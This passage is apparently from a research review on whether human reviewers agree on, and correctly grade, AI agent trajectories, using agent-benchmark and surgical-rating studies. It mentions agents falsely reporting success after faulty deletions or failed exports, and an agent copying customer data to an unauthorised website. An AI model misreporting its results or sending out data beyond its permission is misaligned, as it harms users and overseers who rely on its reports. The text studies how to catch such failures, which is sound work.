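The raw figures from Ma and colleagues are also more informative than the kappa. When three reviewers split on a pass/fail verdict, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Agreement of 89.3 percent over 300 pairs means 32 pairs disagreed, so the experts split on 16 of the 100 trajectories. On roughly one run in six, a single expert's verdict would have depended on which expert a team asked.

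These studies had too few reviewers to show much about how reviewers in general differ. Two newly hired reviewers may agree less than two researchers who work in the same field and studied the same guide.

### From verdicts to error types

*LocalLSTC* is the best test of whether people agree less when the question is more specific, because the same two people answered a broad question and several more specific ones about the same trajectories. They looked for five kinds of "control failure" that remained unresolved when the run ended, plus a sixth category, "other", and could apply several labels to one trajectory. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Li and colleagues report.

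| Label | Meaning | Both reviewers | First only | Second only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any control failure | At least one of the five below | 84 | 9 | 14 | 0.75 |
| Loop | Repeats an action after evidence that it achieved nothing | 37 | 10 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Stop | Ends without enough evidence that the task is complete | 34 | 13 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Stage | Loses track of the current part of the task or skips a requirement | 27 | 10 | 11 | 0.65 |
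| Recover | Notices a problem but responds in a way that does not address it | 31 | 21 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Assess | Takes a failed action for a success, or the reverse | 35 | 6 | 22 | 0.62 |
| Other | A failure of some other kind | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0.47 |

The two researchers gave exactly the same set of labels to 117 of the 185 trajectories, or 63 percent. But these included 60 in which neither found a failure and 10 that both labelled "other". Both found a control failure in 84 trajectories, but they agreed completely on which kinds it involved in only 47 of these, or 56 percent.

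Part of this drop is arithmetic, because five yes-or-no labels offer more ways to differ than one, and each label is rarer than "any control failure", which tends to lower kappa. The kappas are also imprecise, with rough 95 percent intervals of 0.66 to 0.85 for any control failure and 0.48 to 0.75 for "assess". Both intervals are probably too narrow, since the 185 trajectories came from five agents attempting the same 37 tasks.

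More specific questions don't always produce less agreement, though. "Loop", a specific label, has the highest kappa in the table, probably because a repeated action is visible in the log. "Assess" is harder because the reviewer has to work out what the agent believed about its last action. Surgeons similarly agreed more about efficiency than about tissue handling. Reviewers may answer a concrete question about one kind of failure more consistently than a broad question about the whole run.

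The disagreements about "recover" and "assess" are also lopsided, in opposite directions. Only the first reviewer used "recover" in 21 cases, and only the second did in three. For "assess", it was only the second reviewer in 22 cases and only the first in six. The first reviewer may have used "recover" for some of the same episodes that the second labelled "assess". For example, if an agent's file export fails, the agent might try another method that also fails and then report success. One reviewer may see a poor recovery and another a wrong assessment. A clearer rule about such cases might remove many of these disagreements, but it would help less with "stage", where the disagreements run about equally in both directions.

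In the customer-file run from the first section, reviewers could agree on what happened and still assign the failure different types. Any reviewer who noticed the 249 missing customers would call the run a failure. One could then choose "assess" because the agent mistook a faulty deletion for a correct one. Another could choose "stop" because the agent finished without checking whether the original file still existed. The guide allows both labels together, so a third reviewer could choose both.

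The sentence-coding test also found lower agreement with finer categories, but its evidence is much weaker. Gao and colleagues' two coders reached a kappa of 0.87 when they chose among 10 broad actions, such as planning or retrieving information, and 0.72 when they chose among 46 sub-actions. The test covered only 20 sentences, so a single extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.06, and the gap could come from two or three sentences.

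### From error types to locations

None of the six studies had two people search the same trajectory for errors and then compared the steps they marked. Li and colleagues asked for labels for the whole run. Wu and colleagues told their reviewers which turn to score, and Pisupati and colleagues showed theirs which steps a model had flagged. The studies therefore offer no direct evidence on whether agreement falls further when reviewers have to find the error themselves. None of the studies asked reviewers to rate how severe an error was.

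Agreement probably still falls as runs get longer, because each step is another chance to disagree. Suppose two reviewers mark every step as faulty or sound, they agree on 98 percent of steps, and their disagreements are randomly spread across steps. The chance that they agree on every step of an n-step run is 0.98ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Chance of agreeing on every step |
|---|---|
| 14 | 75% |
| 50 | 36% |
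| 200 | 2% |

Real disagreements would cluster around the confusing parts of a run, so the true chances of complete agreement would be higher than these. Complete agreement is also a demanding standard, and partial overlap may be enough for many purposes. But even when two reviewers agree on most individual steps, they may almost never produce the same list of errors for a long run.

### How Counsel graded a model's flags

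*Counsel* gives the search for errors to language models. Pisupati and colleagues ran agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench (customer-service conversations) and DA-Code (data-analysis tasks). Three model judges then examined each step and wrote a short critique wherever they saw an error. Two of the judges were GPT-OSS-120B with different amounts of reasoning, and the third was Qwen3-235B. When examining a step, a judge saw only what had happened up to that step.

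The reviewers were three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience. They studied the guidelines, graded practice trajectories and discussed the results as a group. Their screen showed the full trajectory alongside the judges' flags, so unlike the judges they could use later steps to decide whether an earlier one was a mistake. For each flag they chose one of three labels:

- "Spot on", if both the location and the explanation were right.
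- "Poor reasoning but correct location", if the step contained an error but the critique explained it badly.
- "Should not have flagged", if the step was fine.

All three reviewers independently graded the same first batch of 15 trajectories. They then divided the rest, with one reviewer per trajectory, and a senior annotator checked samples of the work and gave feedback. A customer-service trajectory took about 20 minutes to grade and a data-analysis trajectory about 30.

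So few trajectories had three graders because each took so long to grade. The collection contains 185 customer-service trajectories and 40 data-analysis ones, and grading each once takes about 82 hours. Having all three people grade everything would have taken about 245 hours.

The alpha of about 0.78 comes from 15 trajectories, roughly 7 percent of the collection. At the average of five flags per trajectory, they would contain about 75 flags, but fewer than 75 separate tests of agreement, because several judges could flag the same step. The reviewers had also just finished their training when their agreement was measured, and nobody measured whether they still agreed by the end of the grading.

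A more basic limit is that the reviewers assessed the judges' flags and did not look for errors the judges had missed. They graded only trajectories with at least one flag, which was faster than reading everything from scratch. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the data can show how often a judge's flags are right but not how many errors it overlooks. For the same reason, the alpha measures how well people agree about suspected errors that have already been flagged. The flags may also have influenced the reviewers' judgment, since people can defer to a machine's output.

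The procedure is still a good way to check whether an automated reviewer raises sensible alarms, but it is much less useful for checking whether two people would find the same problems in an unmarked trajectory.

### Why published figures may flatter reviewers

Reviewers in these studies often had evidence that made grading easier. Ma and colleagues gave their experts the criteria for completing the task and a comparison of the database before and after each run. The experts looked for discrepancies in the database and traced them back through the trajectory. In the customer-file example, such a comparison would show that the agent had changed the original file, so a reviewer could fail the run without finding step 3.

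Ma and colleagues sensibly gave people and a model judge the same information so that they could compare the two. They could supply it only because they had built the tasks and knew what the database should contain afterwards. A company reviewing what an agent did for a real customer seldom has a specification of the correct end state.

The guide in *LocalLSTC* requires reviewers to record some failure if the benchmark's automatic score is zero, unless the logs clearly contradict the score. Both reviewers saw the same score, so the rule makes them more likely to agree on many trajectories. Even so, in 21 of the 185 trajectories, one reviewer found a failure and the other found none. They would presumably have disagreed more often without the score.

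Written criteria can have a similar effect. In one LPS-BENCH case, the user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the office credentials". The criterion requires the agent to notice that "product leads" is an undefined group and that several accounts exist. A reviewer who has this criterion only has to check whether the agent asked about them. Much of the 97 percent agreement may therefore come from the criteria, which a model drafted and experts approved before anyone graded a run. Writing criteria in advance is a good way to get consistent grades, and it fits the surgical evidence for specific rubrics. But the agreement doesn't show that two people would independently recognise the same danger in a run without a written criterion.

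Some agreement figures exclude the trajectories on which reviewers disagreed. Chen and colleagues had two reviewers grade 216 trajectories, dropped the six on which the reviewers disagreed, and compared the automated evaluator with the reviewers on the remaining 210. The evaluator matched them on 202, or 96.2 percent. Counting it as wrong on all six excluded trajectories would lower the figure to 93.5 percent, a small difference because the reviewers rarely disagreed. Dropping every trajectory on which reviewers chose different sets of labels would have removed 68 of the 185 in *LocalLSTC*, and those 68 are probably the hardest to grade.

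Discussion before grading is easier to defend if reviewers then grade new items. The two coders in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* discussed 30 sentences, clarified the definitions, and then measured their agreement on 20 others. Their kappa is a fair estimate of how well those two people agree. Someone who has only read the codebook might agree with them less, because written definitions rarely capture everything coders discuss.

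High agreement between people and a model can also be mistaken for evidence about people. Pisupati and colleagues note that earlier work on automated grading, including the AgentRewardBench and MAST datasets, mostly compares a model's final judgments with human ones. In *Counsel* itself, reviewers accepted the location of 216 of the 248 flags raised by Qwen3-235B, or 87 percent. This figure doesn't show how closely they agreed about where all the errors were, because it excludes steps that Qwen3-235B didn't flag. On the same trajectories, reviewers accepted the location of 362 flags raised by GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, so Qwen3-235B must have missed at least 146 of those steps.

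Comparing a model with the average of several people's scores also raises the figure, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between their model grader and the average score of three people. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.87, the average of three has a reliability of 0.95, and a fourth equally reliable reviewer would correlate with that average at √(0.87 × 0.95), or about 0.91. The model's result is therefore what one would expect from another human reviewer, and it doesn't show that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

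Replacing a human grader with a model has not inflated the agreement figures much. Five of the six studies report both human-human and model-human agreement, and in all five the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. In *LocalLSTC*, for example, the kappa for any control failure was 0.75 between the two researchers and about 0.63 between the model and either of them.

Model judges with similar kappas can also differ greatly in strictness. Ma and colleagues compared four model judges with the majority verdict of their experts. They describe all four as in "substantial" agreement with the experts, although the lowest kappa, 0.58, is only "moderate" on the usual scale. The experts passed 44 percent of the trajectories, while the four models passed between 28 and 51 percent. Two teams using different models from this group could therefore report quite different success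 rates for the same agent, and both could cite the study as validation of their judge.

Finally, some studies sample pieces of work that are much easier to grade than a long trajectory. The kappa of 0.87 in *ClawTrack* comes from 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks. The reviewers knew which turn to score, had the record up to that point, and used a rubric that described good and bad work on that particular task. For a finance task, the rubric names the columns the agent should match and the categories it should sort each transaction into. The two example tasks that Wu and colleagues print in full limit the agent to 14 and 15 turns, so the record was probably short too.

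The 0.87 is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The main text reports it as agreement among the experts who wrote the first rubrics, but the appendix it cites for details attributes the same number to the three people who graded turns. Wu and colleagues call it Cohen's kappa, which compares two reviewers, but don't explain how they calculated it for three. They also describe a five-level scale but list six values. Agreement on single turns may well be high, but this figure is weak evidence for any precise estimate.

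### Agreement and trajectory length

None of the six studies appears to report agreement separately for short and long trajectories. This is the most important gap, because long runs are hard to grade when the evidence may lie hundreds of steps apart. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the agent with the longest runs averaged 51 steps, counting the simulated user's steps as well as its own. About one coding session in ten is more than twice that long.

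Differences in agreement between the studies can't be attributed to length alone, because the questions, reviewers and evidence also differ. Single turns, the shortest items, have one of the highest kappas, and the desktop runs have one of the lowest. But Chen and colleagues' reviewers graded whole trajectories and had the highest agreement of all, probably because their question was simple and their criteria were explicit.

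Researchers who already have grades from two people could check whether length affects agreement by splitting their trajectories into a shorter and a longer half and calculating agreement for each. With 50 trajectories in each half and a kappa near 0.78, the margin of error on each kappa is about 0.17, so only a difference of roughly 0.25 between the halves would be detectable. Detecting a smaller but still important decline would take several hundred trajectories.

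They would also have to account for long runs tending to be harder. Li and colleagues report that their own agent averaged 36 steps on tasks involving several applications and succeeded at 32 percent of them. On image-editing tasks, it averaged 14 steps and succeeded at 79 percent. Since kappa depends on how common failure is, it could differ between short and long runs even if reviewers read both equally well. Reporting the four counts for each half would let readers separate the effect of the failure rate from differences in how well reviewers read the runs.

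A cleaner experiment would keep the error the same and change only the length of the trajectory. Researchers could take runs with a known error, insert ordinary, correct work before and after it, and give the short and long versions to different reviewers. If reviewers of the long versions agreed less about where the error was, length would be the likely cause.

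## Whether the grades reviewers agree on are correct

A team can measure agreement with just a second reviewer, but measuring correctness requires an answer from another source, which nobody has for most trajectories. Researchers therefore often treat agreement as a sign that grades are correct. This is reasonable under some conditions, but those conditions tend not to hold when trajectories contain silent errors.

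### The step from agreement to correctness

The inference rests on three premises:

- Both reviewers answer the question that the grade should settle.
- Each is more likely to be right than wrong about the run in front of them.
- A mistake by one reviewer does not make the same mistake by the other more likely.

If all of these hold and each reviewer reaches the right pass-or-fail verdict with probability p, the probability that a shared verdict is right is

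p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If two reviewers each give the correct pass/fail verdict 80 percent of the time (p = 0.80) and make errors independently, a verdict they agree on has a 0.94 probability of being correct, so a second reviewer's agreement cuts the risk of a wrong verdict from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

Reviewers sometimes answer an easier question without noticing. For example, two reviewers judging whether an agent cleaned a customer file properly might both check only whether any email still appears twice. Both would then wrongly pass a file that has no repeated emails but has other errors.

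A reviewer can also be right about most runs but wrong about most runs of one kind. For p = 0.40, the formula gives 0.31, so two reviewers who agree are less likely to be right than either is alone. The table below assumes that 20 runs in 100 contain a silent error, that each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of catching each error, and that each judges 98 percent of the other runs correctly.

| Runs | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree |
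|---|---|---|---|
| 80 without a silent error | 76.8 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 with a silent error | 1.8 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| All 100 | 78.6 | 9.8 | 11.5 |

The reviewers agree on 88 percent of runs, and each is right about 84 percent of the time. With an accuracy of 0.84, the formula gives an error rate of about 3 percent for their shared verdicts. The actual rate is 11 percent, and nearly all of the wrong verdicts are passes for runs with silent errors. These reviewers never influence each other, but their mistakes coincide because the same runs are hard for both. Real reviewers also read the same final report and may have learned from the same guide, so they share more mistakes.

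### Surgeons' ratings and their patients' outcomes

Surgical researchers can check ratings against patients' outcomes. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for one video each of a keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten fellow surgeons, who did not know who was operating, graded each video from 1 to 5. The researchers then looked up the surgeons' results in an audited registry of 10,343 patients.

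| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

This is good evidence that the peers' shared judgment tracked something real, because their opinions could not affect the outcome data. But each quarter contains only five surgeons, and the surgeons picked their own videos. The peers may also have responded partly to speed, as crowd workers do, so the result doesn't show that they could identify what harmed patients.

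A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way and that the finding might not hold for other operations. Surgeons in Illinois have since found a similar link for keyhole removal of the right side of the colon. Seventeen of them each submitted a video, which at least ten peers and two experts graded. After colon surgery, 20.6 percent of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients had complications, compared with 15.5 percent of the highest-rated surgeons' patients. The scores accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in complication rates between surgeons.

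The Illinois researchers separated complications that plausibly depend on technique, such as bleeding and reopened wounds, from those that probably do not. Skill scores had a correlation of −0.51 with the technique-related complications and −0.20 with the others. If highly rated surgeons merely had healthier patients, both correlations should have been about equally strong. But the study had only 17 surgeons, so the difference could be due to chance. The four lowest-rated surgeons performed only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations, so their estimated complication rate depends heavily on a statistical model that pulls estimates from small samples towards the average.

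Ratings predicted much less for sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler weight-loss operation that removes most of the stomach. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results for sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7 percent for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4 percent for the middle half and 5.5 percent for the bottom quarter. In Illinois, by contrast, surgeons' scores for colon surgery also correlated with complications across all the operations they performed.

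One possible reason is that skill in bypass surgery is a poor guide to skill in sleeve surgery. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, avoided that mismatch by having surgeons grade unedited sleeve videos from 25 colleagues. The ratings were still not significantly correlated with overall complications (correlation 0.21, p = 0.30). But the top-rated surgeons' patients had fewer obstructions, less bleeding and fewer repeat operations (0.24 percent against 0.92 percent). Technique may explain some of this, since 83 percent of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the staple line that closes the stomach, while none of the bottom-rated did.

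Complication rates are also a noisy measure of skill. The bottom-rated surgeons averaged 73 sleeve operations a year. At that volume, a surgeon with a true complication rate of 6 percent would typically have an observed rate between about 1 and 11 percent in a year, just by chance. Even perfect ratings of skill would correlate only weakly with such rates, so the lack of a correlation is much weaker evidence that the reviewers are wrong than a strong correlation is that they are right.

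The result also depends on which outcome researchers choose. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that one year after gastric bypass, patients of the best- and worst-rated surgeons had lost almost the same share of their excess weight, 67.2 and 68.5 percent. Diabetes had resolved slightly more often in the worst-rated surgeons' patients. Peer ratings of careful technique may predict bleeding in the week after surgery much better than weight loss a year later.

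### Predicting the result of one operation

All of these studies used a video to predict a surgeon's results over many patients. Grading one trajectory is more like predicting the outcome for the patient in the video, and the evidence that reviewers can do this is mixed. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes 61 stomach-removal operations in which a low OSATS score was associated with about 6.5 times the odds of a major short-term complication. The interval runs from 1.6 to 26, so the effect could be modest or very large. Grüter and colleagues include a study of 20 rectal operations in which the number of errors on the video correlated at 0.61 with blood loss. Blood loss is fairly easy to predict from a video because reviewers can see bleeding.

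*Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) summarises an experiment in which specialist surgeons watched videos of 25 robotic sleeve gastrectomies and predicted which had led to a complication. Complications had followed 13 of the operations. The surgeons' predictions were no better than chance, with 47.3 percent correct. Predicting a complication for every patient would have been correct 52 percent of the time.

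The specialists expected more complications from surgeons with low GEARS scores, but in these 25 videos low scores were not associated with complications. They relied on the same misleading cue, visible technique, so adding more specialists would probably not have helped.

The video of an operation may not contain the information needed to predict complications. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* reviews studies in which surgeons predicted complications for patients they knew. It reports C-statistics, the probability that a patient who had a complication had received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A C-statistic of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the two studies that compared predictions before and after the operation, it rose from 0.64 to 0.65 and from 0.78 to 0.81, so performing the operation improved the surgeons' predictions only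 slightly.

The difference between a surgeon's track record and a single operation probably matters for agents too, though this is an inference. If ten engineers rate a typical run from each of several agents, their average scores may help predict which agent will fail more often over thousands of runs, but they are weaker support for a verdict on one run. An agent's run is easier to check than an operation, however, because reviewers who know where to look can often find its outcome in the record of the run or in the files the agent changed.

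### High agreement with almost no accuracy

*Expanded Access to Video-Based Laparoscopic Skills Assessments* (Lund, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 61 surgeons from ten institutions. Each surgeon watched two people transfer pegs with keyhole instruments and graded them with two grading tools, OSATS and MISTELS (which scores basic keyhole exercises). None of the surgeons had training in either grading tool. Six experienced proctors served as expert raters, and the accuracy figures presumably compare the surgeons' grades with theirs.

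| Tool | Agreement among surgeons | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OSATS | 0.75 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| MISTELS | 0.85 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29) |

This pattern could arise if the surgeons all differed from the proctors in strictness by the same amount. For example, the proctors might give the two performances 2 and 4 out of 5, while every surgeon gives them 3 and 5. The surgeons would agree perfectly with one another but never with the proctors. Chance agreement with the proctors would also be zero, because the two groups have no scores in common, so kappa would be (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. Yet the surgeons would put the performances in the same order as the proctors, with the same two-point gap.

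Kappa would still be zero if every surgeon gave the performances 5 and 3, which reverses the order. An accuracy of 0.02 could therefore mean that the surgeons scored every performance a point too high, which is easy to correct, or that they could not tell good work from bad. With only two performances, the agreement figure also depends heavily on how different the two were. Researchers who measure accuracy should report kappa, the average difference from the reference scores, and whether the ranking was right.

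Lund and colleagues conclude that untrained surgeons can complete such assessments with substantial reliability and little difficulty. Given their accuracy figures, that conclusion is too generous for any use that involves a pass mark. The surgeons found the grading easy on average, which may be concerning if they were also getting it wrong.

### Silent errors in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people notice an AI agent's silent errors. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

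Participants had to pass hidden automatic checks before handing in a task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed, but code with a visible failure did not and came with a comment describing the problem. Because the checks forced participants to deal with visible failures, the study is a much better test of silent defects than of visible ones.

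Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. They recognised the defect through a targeted test in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more by less targeted means. In the remaining 43 tasks, they handed in faulty code, usually after checking something.

| How far the participant got | Tasks handed in with the defect |
|---|---|
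| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The billing task shows why generic checks fail. The program had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a participant has to consider that the agent might have mishandled refunds.

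Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed or failed to fix the defect. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they did not. One participant said of the supplied test cases and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

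Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. A project could ask reviewers how closely they checked each run and look again at runs where a reviewer reports checking less closely than usual. Comparing ratings between reviewers would be less useful, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others.

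Resolved tasks also took longer than unresolved ones, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates the extra time people needed to find it. Participants with more programming skill resolved a larger share of the defects, from 17 percent for beginners to 57 percent for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

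These results also let us check directly whether agreement between reviewers indicates that they are right. About twelve people worked separately on each defective program. The comparison below uses every possible pair of people who worked on the same program and counts a resolved defect as a right verdict.

| Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence | Pairs that agree | Agreeing pairs that are wrong |
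|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 83% | 100% |
| Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 59% | 92% |
| Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 52% | 82% |
| Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 45% | 60% |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 45% | 50% |
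| Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 59% | 8% |

Pairs of reviewers agree most often on the back-to-back classes, where every pair that agrees is wrong. Across all six programs, 58 percent of pairs agree, and 68 percent of the pairs that agree are wrong. A majority vote would have caught only the refund error and would have tied on the tags.

This is a harsh test because every program in it is faulty, and pairs would presumably have done much better on correct ones. The participants were also finishing a task, not grading one, and a few of the wrong "verdicts" came from people who saw the defect but failed to repair it. Still, independent approval from two people provides little reassurance about a run if its likely faults are ones that most people miss.

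After seeing the results of the first round, participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second, up from 10 of 36. About the same share made some additional check in both rounds, but participants recognised the defect more often in the second. Feedback seems to have improved the quality of checking, although practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came between the two, participants resolved the defect in 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

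The evidence may be weaker than that because the reported counts don't match. The paper also reports that participants resolved 40 percent of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 tasks, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing task belongs to the second group, that group's result is 2 of 11, and the p-value of a simple test on the tasks rises from about 0.02 to 0.14.

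These were single functions that a person could read in a few minutes. Silent errors are probably harder to find in a run with hundreds of steps, because the reviewer has far more to check and often cannot run the code. But a professional reviewer whose only job is to find faults may look more carefully than someone who wants to finish a task. No study has yet measured which effect is larger.

### Ways to check grades of trajectories

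Teams can apply the same method to long trajectories by planting errors in runs and counting how many the reviewers find. They also need runs without planted errors, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every planted error. Editing a finished run is risky because the later steps have to be consistent with the edit. In the customer-file run, a new deletion rule would change the row count in step 2 and the figures in the final report. If those weren't updated, a reviewer might notice the mismatch instead of the error. It is safer to introduce the error at one step and let the agent continue from there.

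The detection rate from planted errors depends on which errors the team plants. If Dissanayake and colleagues had used only the refund and tag defects, their participants would have resolved 15 of 24, or 63 percent. With only the back-to-back classes and the dropped attendees, they would have resolved 4 of 24, or 17 percent. A team can also plant only errors it has thought of, so the test leaves out errors that both the team and the reviewers would overlook. Reviewers who know about the test may also search harder than usual. One participant in the study checked more thoroughly in the second round after suspecting "a trap in the questions".

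Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 40 percent of the planted errors and report 20 real ones, the runs probably contain about 20/0.40 = 50 real errors, provided that these are as easy to find as the planted ones. Another estimate uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists, but it can be too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of errors. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. If both find the same 12, the estimate is 12 × 12/12 = 12, even if they both missed others.

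Re-execution means repeating the agent's recorded actions on a copy of the starting state. It shows whether the record is accurate and whether the reported result is reproducible, so it catches invented outputs and claims about commands that the agent never ran. It doesn't show whether the actions were right. Repeating the deletion in the customer-file run would give 4,611 rows again and seem to confirm the false report. A reviewer has to change the input to expose the error, for example by running the same rule on two customers who both lack an email address. Actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or making a payment, are also hard to repeat safely.

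A script could check the end state of the customer-file run by confirming that the new file has 4,860 rows (the 5,000 original rows minus the 140 true duplicates) and that the original file is unchanged. This would catch both silent errors, however convincing the agent's report was. But somebody has to know the right answer and think of every requirement. The automatic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* also examined the end state, and they missed every silent defect. An end-state check also doesn't cover how the agent produced the file, so it would pass an agent that copied the customers' details to an unauthorised website before producing the right file.

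Some failures appear only later, when a customer complains or an engineer has to undo a change. They include errors that nobody thought to plant or check for, but they arrive slowly, and people may never notice some of them or may blame the wrong run. If a team deploys only the runs that reviewers pass, later failures can reveal bad passes, but the team won't learn which rejected runs were fine unless it tries some of them in a safe copy of the system.

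Whichever test a team uses, it should include runs that the reviewers agreed to pass. Many projects send only disagreements to a third reviewer. In the example of 100 runs, that reviewer would see the 11 or 12 disputed runs but none of the roughly 10 that both reviewers had wrongly passed. Checking a random sample of agreed passes can uncover such errors. If a thorough check of 60 agreed passes finds no errors, the true rate of wrong passes is probably below about 5 percent. If the check catches only half of the errors, that upper limit rises to about 10 percent.

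## Fatigue and drift during long reviews

Checking a sample of trajectories that reviewers agreed to pass can show that they miss errors, but not whether they would have caught those errors an hour earlier. People tend to blame late mistakes on fatigue, but they use the word for at least five different effects. Suppose a reviewer spends an afternoon grading ten long trajectories. Their vigilance may decline within one trajectory, so that they read step 300 less carefully than step 30. Their performance may also decline across the session, so that they read all of the tenth trajectory less well than the first. Their severity may drift, making them harsher or more lenient even though they read as well as before. An average trajectory may look poor to them because the previous one was excellent. Finally, they may give one dramatic mistake too much weight in the overall grade because it is easy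 to remember.

Rest should help with declining attention but may do little about contrast effects or memorable moments, which can also mislead a rested reviewer. Each effect would leave a different pattern in the grades.

| Effect | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Declining vigilance within one item | Reviewers miss an error more often when it comes late in the record, even in the first item of the day |
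| Decline across a session | Reviewers judge later items less accurately wherever the errors are, and recover after a break |
| Drift in severity | Grades for equally good items move up or down over time, but the ranking stays the same |
| Contrast with the previous item | Grades are lower after a good item and higher after a bad one, with no trend over the session |
| Overweighting of memorable moments | The overall grade differs from the average grade for the parts, in the direction of the best, worst or last part |

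Drift is easy to mistake for declining attention because a reviewer who becomes more lenient also misses more errors. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of faulty runs that a reviewer flags and F is the share of sound runs that they flag, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling faulty runs from sound ones, and a higher c means that they are more reluctant to flag anything.

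| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Later, if more lenient | 66% | 10% | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Later, if less attentive | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The reviewer catches 66 percent of faulty runs in both later cases, so a team that counted only missed errors could not tell whether the reviewer needed a break or a reminder of the standard.

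### Robotic surgery, minute by minute

To find out whether a surgeon's apparent skill changes during an operation, Kelly and colleagues cut 12 videos of practising surgeons performing robotic surgery, each 12 to 15 minutes long, into one-minute clips. They chose six videos each from the top and bottom fifths of 343 recordings, which a crowd had already scored as whole videos on the GEARS skill scale. Most of the 343 scores were between 20 and 22 out of 25.

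The researchers recruited forty crowd workers for each video. The workers watched its clips in random order, scored each clip on the five GEARS items and wrote a reason for every score. The researchers also included a question about the surgeon's speed, told workers not to answer it, and discarded ratings from those who did. This left 18 to 36 ratings per clip and 298 to 483 per video.

For each video, the researchers fitted a model that predicted scores from the minute shown and how generously the worker usually scored. Including the minute improved the model for 11 of the 12 videos. Within a video, the clips' average scores varied by 2.11 to 5.59 points, with no obvious trend from beginning to end.

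Some of that range is due to chance. If a worker's scores for equally good clips had a standard deviation of 3 points, the averages of 27 workers would have a standard error of about 0.6, and 13 such averages would typically span about 1.9 points even if the surgeon's skill never changed. Chance could therefore explain most of a 2.11-point range, but not most of a 5.59-point range. Even the larger differences may not reflect changes in skill, because Kelly and colleagues divided the videos by time rather than activity, so one clip might show delicate stitching and the next an easy cut.

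These changes are large compared with the differences between surgeons. The 12 surgeons' averages over all their clips had a standard deviation of only 0.71 points, even though the researchers had picked them from opposite ends of the range. A crowd that saw one minute of each operation could easily rank them wrongly. In the playback-speed study of 56 robotic operations, Kelly and colleagues labelled surgeons as "expert" or "proficient" from videos of up to 15 minutes, then had a crowd score only the first minute. The label changed for 22 of the 56 surgeons. About 28 labels would have changed if the first minute had contained no information about the longer score.

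### Whether limited attention explains the whole-video scores

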